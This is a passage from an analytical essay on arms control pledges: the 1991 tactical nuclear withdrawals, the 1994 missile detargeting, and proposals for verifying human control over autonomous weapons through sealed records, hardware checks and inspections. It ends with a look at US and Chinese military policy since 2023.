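A threat to retaliate also requires a state to keep the means ready. In December 1943, for example, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs for possible retaliation. The gas injured hundreds of sailors and civilians, and doctors at first did not know what they were treating. If states pledge to require human approval for attacks, a state that wants to threaten retaliation in kind needs weapons that can already work without an operator. A rival that sees such weapons cannot tell whether their owner is preparing to retaliate or to cheat.

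Later treaties removed the legal right to retaliate in kind. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) require states "never under any circumstances" to use such weapons, as quoted in The Trench, and most states have withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. The chemical weapons convention has inspectors, so it relies less on each side's fear of the other's gas.

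### Short-range nuclear weapons

Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 1991 they included artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and short-range missiles. The United States had nearly 5,000 of them overseas, and estimates of the Soviet arsenal ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017).

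On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances". He said the United States would do this whatever Moscow did, and invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to take similar steps. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, making the restraint reciprocal, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added further cuts in January 1992. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

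Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* cites estimates that the American tactical nuclear arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and that the Soviet, later Russian, arsenal fell from at least 15,000 to 3,590. Together the two sides took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, more than any nuclear arms treaty had achieved.

The two governments had a strong shared interest in these pledges. Each was safer if the other kept its promise and also if it kept its own. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and for a time Washington did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear weapons. It worried most about battlefield weapons because they were spread over many units and republics. According to Corin, the Soviet military shared this worry and had already begun to bring these weapons back to Russia from several republics.

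The weapons had also lost much of their value to the United States. According to Corin, a study for Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, found nuclear artillery unreliable, expensive and largely obsolete, because conventional weapons had become more accurate. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have scrapped the weapons it had promised to dismantle anyway. If so, Russia's pledge was the kind of commitment Downs and colleagues describe, one that is easy to keep because it requires little change in behavior. But the Pentagon's policy staff had strongly opposed even eliminating nuclear artillery, and Bush went further than Powell's staff had recommended. The pledges therefore probably made the American cuts faster and deeper than they would otherwise have been.

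The dispute over whether Russia kept its pledges has lasted more than twenty years. It has been hard to settle because the pledges were made in televised speeches, and nobody defined what counted as eliminating a weapon or moving it to central storage. UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* adds that the two sides never agreed on the data and announced only proportions. Suppose Russia had 4,000 warheads of one type and destroyed half, leaving 2,000. An American analyst who believed it had started with 3,000 would expect to find 1,500 and might take the other 500 as evidence of cheating. Even the American figures do not match. Corin notes that the United States promised to eliminate 850 Lance missile warheads, but records later showed that it had dismantled 1,170.

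In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior American arms control official, raised questions in Moscow about Russian compliance. Russia's foreign ministry replied that Russia had carried out its pledges practically in full. The State Department said Russia had been keeping them "for the most part", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Debate Tactical Nuclear Arms*. A year later a Russian general told the Americans that he could not say Russia would fulfil every pledge. By 2020 Washington had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate all its ground forces' nuclear warheads, although the evidence it cited was about fifteen years old.

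Meanwhile the promise had become harder for Russia to keep. Its conventional army had fallen apart after the Soviet collapse, and in 1993 Moscow dropped the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that Russia was relying more on nuclear weapons to compensate, and might put tactical ones back on ships. The United States had the best conventional weapons in the world and didn't need to do the same. A pledge on human control could also become harder for one side to keep, since a country short of soldiers or pilots has more to gain from autonomous weapons.

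The American pledge is now also in doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Navy carried a nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines from the mid-1980s, and Barack Obama retired it in 2010. Donald Trump proposed a new one in his first term, Joe Biden tried to cancel it, and Congress then required the navy to field it. The U.S. Navy's *President Trump Announces New Battleship* (December 2025) lists a nuclear cruise missile among the planned ship's weapons. If the navy carried it in normal times, that would end the 1991 withdrawal from surface ships. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that in February 2026 a senior State Department official called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

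Supporters of the new missile present it partly as an answer to Russian cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Russia failed to match the American withdrawal at sea, and points to the Kalibr cruise missiles on Russian warships. Those missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Gorbachev promised to put the nuclear warheads in storage, not to stop building missiles that could carry them. Kalibr missiles on ships therefore do not prove a breach, though Russia could be hiding one.

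A missing approval step would be even harder to detect. A Kalibr missile and its warhead are separate objects, so a spy or satellite might notice a warhead leaving a depot, but an approval step may be only a line of code or a habit.

In one respect, the 1991 withdrawals did more for human control than the Lima statement, because they gave more people a chance to refuse an order to use the weapons. A ship's captain cannot fire a warhead that is in a central depot. Someone has to order its release, guards have to hand it over, and crews have to move and load it, which takes hours or days. Both countries gave up little military strength, because they still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons ready to fire. An army that put a similar delay between its drones and the front would lose much of the drones' value.

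Making the 1991 pledges legally binding would not necessarily have made Russia more reliable. The United States first complained in 2013 that Russia was breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was binding. Russia denied it for six years, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The treaty did give the United States a commission where it could complain and a formal way to leave. Under the 1991 pledges, it had to raise its doubts in ordinary diplomatic meetings, and neither side had to give notice before reversing course.

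### Missiles aimed at nobody

On 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their countries' long-range nuclear missiles would no longer be targeted. They described this in the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) as the first time since the start of the nuclear age that the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces "day-to-day" as if they were enemies. Russia made similar arrangements with Britain and China that year.

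China took longer to reach an agreement with the United States. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that Beijing had wanted an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first in exchange. Russia had made China such a promise in 1994, but Clinton refused. In June 1998 China nevertheless agreed that the two countries would "not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other", in the words of the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Ten days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*, the Pentagon said it understood that the two sides had not yet worked out any details. It also said that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had given China nothing new.

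To keep the promise, the United States removed the targets from three of its four types of missile and aimed the fourth, the Minuteman III, at the ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia set its missiles to what it called a "zero flight plan". Blair testified that the Russian missiles still had their wartime targets in memory, and that the General Staff in Moscow could restore the targets of all its silo-based missiles with one order in ten seconds. He put Russia's total response time for a nuclear warning at 15 minutes, so restoring the targets would take about 1 percent of that time. American missiles could switch back just as fast. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* reported that Russian military leaders were not at all worried by the change.

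Nobody could check the change either, because there was no provision for verification and Russia did not let outside observers confirm it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, supporters pointed mainly to symbolism and to a possible benefit in an accident, since a missile launched by mistake might not hit a city. In 1998 Clinton went further and said that the agreement with China would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. But changing a missile's target does not prevent its launch. Blair also found that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its wartime target, while an American one would fall in the ocean. If he was right, the accident benefit went mostly to Russia.

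Blair also described how, after the 1994 promise, the Russian General Staff could still launch land-based missiles by remote control from command posts near Moscow, without any action by the crews. Soviet engineers had also tested a link that would have let political leaders fire some of the missiles without the General Staff. The promise changed where the missiles pointed on an ordinary day, but not how many people could refuse an order to fire them.

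A human approval step that exists only in software resembles a missile's target setting, because one message might remove it from a whole fleet of drones. But approval steps matter much more than target settings. The leaders of 1994 expected to re-aim their missiles if war came, and the same people would have decided whether to fire either way. A pledge of human control has to hold during a war or crisis, when the side that drops it gains the most, and dropping it takes a person out of the decision. An approval step may also be harder to remove in practice than a target setting is to change, because an army that has trained its officers to approve each strike cannot be sure how its weapons will perform without them.

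In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed their earlier statements that they were not aiming nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state (text at the American Presidency Project). Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin publicly ordered a higher state of readiness for his nuclear forces. Outside observers could follow some of Russia's submarine and bomber activity, but they could not see whether its missiles were still not aimed at any state.

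## Whether a rival's human control can be checked

Nobody outside the Russian and American armed forces could see where their missiles were aimed after 1994, and it is just as hard to see whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack. The same drone can wait for that approval or let its software pick the target. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that the change might take no more than a software switch. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

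Missile silos were much easier to check than human control is. A silo is big and stays in place, and by the early 1970s American and Soviet satellites could count silos without anyone's permission. Silos also take months to build, so a count stayed nearly accurate for months. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit satellites with making the first SALT agreement possible, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. A count of drones shows only how many might be able to operate without a human, and their owner can change overnight how they operate.

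A ban on all armed drones would remove the need to check for human control, and inspectors could verify it by looking for bomb bays and missile mountings. But about 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, did not expect them to give these up soon. He also ruled out inspecting the control software, because armed forces would find that far too intrusive and the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. A US commission on AI and national security had already called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann proposes checking after an attack whether a person controlled it, since no one can prove in advance what a weapon will do.

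### Sealed records

The scheme that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, and that Altmann later updated, has five steps.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software computes a hash from the record. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record, and nobody can work backwards from it to the contents.
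3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the command. A second box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The station sends its code to the weapon's box straight after the attack.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares the two.

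If the command came before the shot, it could have caused the shot, and the station's code in the weapon's box shows that the station and the weapon were in contact. In the 2024 version, the organisation could also choose attacks at random to check. It would wait until a record could no longer affect the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. Reasons to ask for a record would include reactions too fast for a person and a swarm that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could direct.

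A thief would learn nothing from the codes. An enemy can learn more from an opened record, even a year later, because it shows how well the cameras see and how long operators take to decide. The state can choose to release only part of the record, but a smaller release proves less.

A matching code proves that nobody has changed the record since the device sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to show that a particular person gave a command. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, has a related limit, since its log protects the authorisation of an action but not the account of what happened next. The box on the weapon is meant to fill that gap.

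A state could still keep some weapons off the register, stage approvals that involved no real decision, or refuse to open its records once a war was going badly. Altmann writes that researchers have yet to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. Honest states would also have trouble proving human control. If jamming cuts the link after an operator has approved a target, the weapon's box never receives the station's code, and half the evidence is missing. The scheme therefore works worst under jamming, which is also when states have the most reason to automate.

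### Whether the person had time to judge

A valid record may show only that someone pressed a button. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents, says a record of human approval should include who approved, on what authority, what information they saw, what they decided and when. An inspector who knew when the person saw the information and when they decided could work out how long they had. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated cyber defence, sets a suitable test, under which a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time.

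The officer in Ford's example, who approves 80 targets an hour, would leave a perfect set of sealed records, each showing a decision time of 45 seconds. Whether that breaks a pledge depends on the pledge's wording, and so far no pledge between rivals sets a minimum time. The records would at least give the two sides a number to argue about, but they would also show an enemy how fast it must act to move before the other side can decide.

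Records could also show how many people had to consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design in which a military registers each autonomous system and may require several officers to consent to certain types of attack, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force on its own. This is close to a distributed human veto, but the officers set their conditions in advance and software applies them at the system's own speed, so nobody has to be watching when the weapon fires. A rival could confirm that several officers had set conditions, but could not tell whether any of them would have refused a particular attack.

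Governments have shown limited interest in sharing such evidence. The A Coruña text invites states to keep audit trails, but for their own use. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament talks, recorded complaints in early 2026 that the UN draft on autonomous weapons lacked previously agreed language on traceability.

### Checks inside the weapon

Another approach would build the check into the weapon's hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that lets others check claims about what the chip has done and will do. They write mainly about data centres, but suggest that a drone's owner might use such a processor to give assurances about how the drone makes decisions.

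In the simpler version, the processor only reports, and the drone's owner can stop the reports at any moment. The other side would notice and could respond in kind, so Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it. In a stricter version, the processor would block any attack made without approval, but the owner might replace the processor when war came. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to prevent this, and how to let a rival check the installation without learning too much about the drone.

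Neither side would trust a processor that the other had built alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also sample devices at random from the factory. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one device from a tampered batch of 1,000. However, the June 2026 White House memorandum rules out giving an adversary this kind of power over American weapons.

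Most other work on checking AI agreements concerns the development of advanced models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They designed the system for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on evidence that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A drone that carries one small processor is far below either scale. But whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence depend on people and do not require a minimum amount of computing power.

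### Exercises, bases and witnesses

An army that plans to fight without operators has to practise doing so. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing in fully autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they recommend routine inspections wherever armed forces develop, test, store or use remotely operated and nearly autonomous weapons. Altmann also proposes observers at manoeuvres and exchanges of basic data on each type of drone, modelled on the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

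Observers at training exercises could learn whether units train to wait for approval, what they do when the communications link fails and who has authority to let them continue. This would be good evidence of the units' habits, which change more slowly than software. It would not show what units do after the observers leave, and a state could rehearse in simulators, out of the observers' sight. The observers would also see the state's tactics, equipment and weak points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but lists a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as likely large barriers.

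People inside the armed forces see more than any outside observer. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple to set up, though the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Few would come forward in a state that severely punishes such reports.

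Requiring many people to act before an attack gives each of them a chance to refuse, and it also means that many people would witness any change in the rules. As a government replaces planners, pilots and launch crews with software, it removes people who might refuse an order or tell someone about it.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Any of these checks gives a rival some access to a state's forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. For a deal to work, the watching state must see enough for the other to expect a response to cheating. But it must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

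States can agree without inspections if spying alone reveals enough. Britain, the United States, Japan and others limited battleships between the world wars because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships for years. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspectors, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

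Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Proving that they had stopped would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security to inspectors while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

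Narrower checks can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s the United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower checks, including a factory sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

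The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets looks severe for human approval. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst when the restricted item is small, quick to produce, similar to permitted items and close to other secrets. An approval step fits all four descriptions. A rival that learned how a drone behaves without its radio link would also learn whether to jam it.

Sealed records were designed to reduce this problem. A state keeps the information at home until it has lost most of its value, and a third party handles the codes. Coe and Vaynman see neutral monitors as one solution, but warn that a state may doubt their impartiality or fear that its enemy has infiltrated them. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

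A state cannot prove in advance that its software will comply, even by allowing full access. A government could let inspectors into every base and still be unable to prove that its drones will wait for approval next week. Their argument therefore also needs amending, because they assume that enough access always proves compliance and that the only question is whether a state will risk allowing it. Access helps only if it continues, which makes it more dangerous for the state, or if it comes after the event, which makes detection slower.

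### What faster detection buys

The harm from delay is easiest to see in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the worked example. A state gets 10 per period under mutual restraint, 12 while it cheats unnoticed, and 4 once both sides automate. Suppose the state values each period at 0.8 times the one before.

Permanent restraint is worth

10 + 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.8² + … = 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

A cheat whose breach stays hidden for n periods gets 12 in each of them and 4 in every later one. The total is

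12(1 − 0.8ⁿ)/0.2 + 4 × 0.8ⁿ/0.2 = 60 − 40 × 0.8ⁿ.

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 50 ≥ 60 − 40 × 0.8ⁿ, which simplifies to 0.8ⁿ ≥ ¼. Since 0.8⁶ is about 0.262 and 0.8⁷ is about 0.210, restraint is at least as good if breaches are discovered within six periods, but cheating is better if discovery takes seven or more.

| Periods before the breach surfaces | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
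|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 50 |
| 6 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 7 | 51.6 | 50 |
| 12 | 57.3 | 50 |
| Never | 60.0 | 50 |

If cheating is worth 12, as estimated, detecting it after either one period or six is enough to deter it, but the shorter delay leaves more room for error in that estimate. If cheating is actually worth 13, only the one-period delay still deters it.

The length of a period depends on how quickly the advantage matters. In peacetime a government might think in years, and Altmann's delay of up to a year would be short enough. In a war it might think in months, so a one-year delay would last twelve periods and the government would gain by cheating. To prevent this, the treaty organisation would have to open records within six months, when they would be more useful to an enemy than after a year.

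The delay also includes the time the victim takes to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In July 2014, the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, and it withdrew five years later. If each period is a year, that response took five of the six periods, not counting the time Russia's breach stayed hidden.

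Detection need not be certain, however. With the same payoffs, a one-in-twelve chance of exposure in each period is enough to make cheating no better than restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a breach has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in each period. With five such people, the chance of exposure is about 5 percent, too low to remove the advantage of cheating. With nine it is almost 9 percent, just enough, and with fifty it is about 39 percent.

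Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar result for a possible US–China pause in developing advanced AI. With his illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time to respond is enough to deter it. But as both countries accumulate computing power, the time available shrinks from 12 months at the start to under 6 months two years later, even if the visible gap between them stays the same. Monitoring has to become more intensive to compensate, and in his example, after about 19 months it costs more than the two countries are willing to pay.

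As a rival buys more drones that already have the software to attack without human control, a decision to cheat would take less time to affect the battlefield. Inspections that were enough when the states signed may therefore not be enough a few years later.

### Pledges that need little checking

States keep some arms control promises without inspection. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although the agreements contain no compliance measures. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Wan and colleagues regard such agreements as fragile, but the 40 percent figure does not show how often states broke them, and some may lack inspectors because states saw little to gain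 by cheating.

The same arithmetic supports this reply. If secret automation yields 10.5 instead of 12, restraint holds even if a breach stays hidden for up to eleven periods. If it yields 16, restraint holds only if a breach stays hidden for no more than three. If it yields 10 or less, a state has no reason to cheat, even without monitoring.

A country with secure submarines probably gains little by taking the decision to use nuclear weapons away from a person. Requiring a leader's approval also adds little delay when a large operation takes weeks to prepare. Pledges about these decisions may need no more than regular talks in which each side explains who decides and when that person can still stop the attack. Removing human control offers much larger gains for drones under jamming and for automated counterattacks in cyberspace, which also leave the poorest evidence of whether a person was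 in control.

But the reward for cheating can grow as machines improve, and a system of checks takes years to build. Altmann suggests that states could begin keeping sealed records before any treaty, as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. A government accused of letting a machine choose a target could then use them to respond.

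## What armed forces did while the pledges stood

If pledges of restraint ease the pressure to automate, they should have affected what governments did after February 2023, when the United States launched its declaration and the first REAIM summit met. Officials defending a limit on their own forces would cite a rival's promise. Weapons programmes would avoid the areas the pledges cover. People who want faster automation would stop arguing that rivals ignore such limits. Each of these could also happen for other reasons, but if none of them happened, it would be hard to credit the pledges with easing the pressure.

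### The limits in the Pentagon's directive

The main American limit, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is older than the pledges. Its current version took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before Washington announced its declaration, and keeps the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Designers must let commanders and operators exercise that judgment, but commanders and operators may do so while planning an operation, so a person need not approve each attack. The weapon must then finish its attack within the time and area they intended, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. Operators need training, controls they can understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

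The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon system. Instead, it requires senior officials to approve most of them.

| Weapon | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not needed |
| Supervised weapon defending crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at equipment | Not needed |
| Supervised weapon defending uncrewed vehicles, firing only at equipment | Not needed |
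| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment | Not needed |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that also has a semi-autonomous mode | Needed before development and again before fielding |

Three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can stop the military from fielding a weapon, though they don't rule on each use of force. The review also covers weapons that can fire with or without a crew's approval, so a drone maker can't avoid it by promising that crews will normally approve each shot. But the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, and the directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had needed the review, and experts told it that the 2023 rewrite of the directive added no major new limits.

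The directive justifies these rules by citing the law of war and the danger that a weapon will attack an unintended target. It mentions adversaries only as people who will try to deceive or disable American weapons, and nothing in it depends on what China or Russia promises.

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official cited US law and department policy, not any promise by a rival. The official also claimed that under the department's directive on autonomous weapons, an operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That is wrong, because the directive lets officials approve weapons that need no further human input once activated.

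Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the rules has to include what adversaries are doing, because American forces will have to respond to their new capabilities.

Congress has considered turning the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the judgment standard and the review process into law and require that operators can supervise and stop a system. It would also require records of how each system selected its targets, similar to the evidence that Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to seal. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

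The Senate draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang traces this ban to a proposal that members of both parties made in 2023, a year before Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima, although the shared principle makes the ban the most likely place to find reciprocal reasoning. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's stricter proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, a subject that the Lima sentence does not cover either.

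American conduct on testing has moved away from what the US declaration promises. Liang reports that in 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to cut by two-thirds the budget of its operational testing office, which the directive makes responsible for judging whether autonomous weapons have passed realistic tests. The request did not breach the declaration, because a smaller office might still test enough weapons and Congress sets the budget. But it suggests that the declaration carried little weight when officials chose what to cut.

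### An "AI-first" force and a new command

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. He also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The strategy presents military AI as a race and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect systems.

Officials also cited China that winter, during the dispute with Anthropic over using its model in fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News in February that the department had to be prepared for what China was doing. In March the Associated Press reported his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave about 90 seconds to respond. The directive already exempts supervised defences against such sudden attacks from senior review.

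The memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June, 19 months after Lima, went further by charging that competitors neglect human oversight. It does not mention that China had affirmed human control over nuclear decisions. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described it as ordering a sweeping revision of limits from the Biden years. The White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, due in early September, and an annual review. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

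No replacement had appeared in public by late September, when the administration turned to organisation. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star officer. The command would buy weapons and shape how units use them. Hegseth's main reason was that Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 1 October ordered a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command for the army (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). In mid-October, Hegseth said that each service would set up a component of the joint command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare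 Command*).

The Shenzhen understanding on major military operations did not slow these plans. A memo dated 30 November, ten days after Bessent described the understanding, set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders were to consult Congress by the end of December. The leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary law.

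The command does not break any American pledge. Its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft can have a pilot on the ground who approves every shot. The Senate committee proposed a similar command in the same bill as its rules on human judgment, so its members evidently thought the two were compatible.

The command may nevertheless make later limits harder to adopt. The November memo also called for the services to receive instructions by 4 December on career fields in robotics. Within a few years, many officers' promotions will depend on autonomous systems, and those officers could press for looser limits, as German submarine officers did in the Second World War.

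The third sign, that advocates of automation stop citing rivals to justify it, is also missing. In August 2023, six months after Washington and Beijing had endorsed the call to action in The Hague, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to the size of China's forces. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, from November 2026, names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threats behind its recommendations. It proposes about $92 billion more in discretionary spending than the Pentagon had requested, for drones and many other things.

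Of these statements, only the June memorandum directly accuses competitors of neglecting human oversight, which is the claim the pledges should have weakened. Hicks and the committee were worried about how many weapons China has, which a pledge on human control would not change.

### China's doctrine and its definition

The Chinese armed forces expect what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI and uncrewed systems take over much of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In October 2022 Xi told the Communist Party congress that the armed forces should speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, ten months after the Lima pledge, the military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and robotic "wolves".

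Spectators at a parade cannot tell whether an aircraft needs a person's approval to fire. Other evidence concerns decision support. In October 2025 Reuters described research at Xi'an Technological University on a planning system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters also noted that Chinese defence officials had publicly committed to human control over weapons. Using such a system can be consistent with that commitment, since a commander can approve a plan that no person has had time to examine.

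China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is much narrower than its general language about human control. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China gave lethal autonomous weapon systems five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- they operate without human intervention throughout their task
- nobody can stop them once they start
- they kill regardless of conditions or targets
- they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations

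Hardly any armed force would want a weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area, finds enemy radars and destroys them. It has existed since the early 1990s, and China bought it that decade. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But China's definition excludes it because it attacks only radars and does not learn. In 2022 China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control.

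Even the narrow ban would have applied only to use, not development. On the day in April 2018 that China announced its support for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms, as the analyst Elsa Kania pointed out in *Lawfare*. In September 2026 China joined the consensus on the UN experts' much broader definition. That was a real change of position, though the text does not ban everything that fits the definition.

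Chinese officials cite American conduct, as the security minister, Chen Yixin, did with the strikes on Iran, but they do not appear to have cited an American promise as a reason for restraint.

The party leadership also has its own reason to keep people in charge, whatever Washington does. It insists on the party's absolute control over the army, and a machine that could start a war without orders would threaten that. But this is a reason only to keep control at the top, and the fear of disloyal officers that McGuire saw behind the Soviet automatic launch system could lead the leadership to favor automation.

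### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the clearest evidence of what pushes armed forces towards autonomy. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. Small attack drones depend on a video link to a pilot, and jamming often cuts that link in the last few hundred metres of flight, when the drone is low and close to the jammer.

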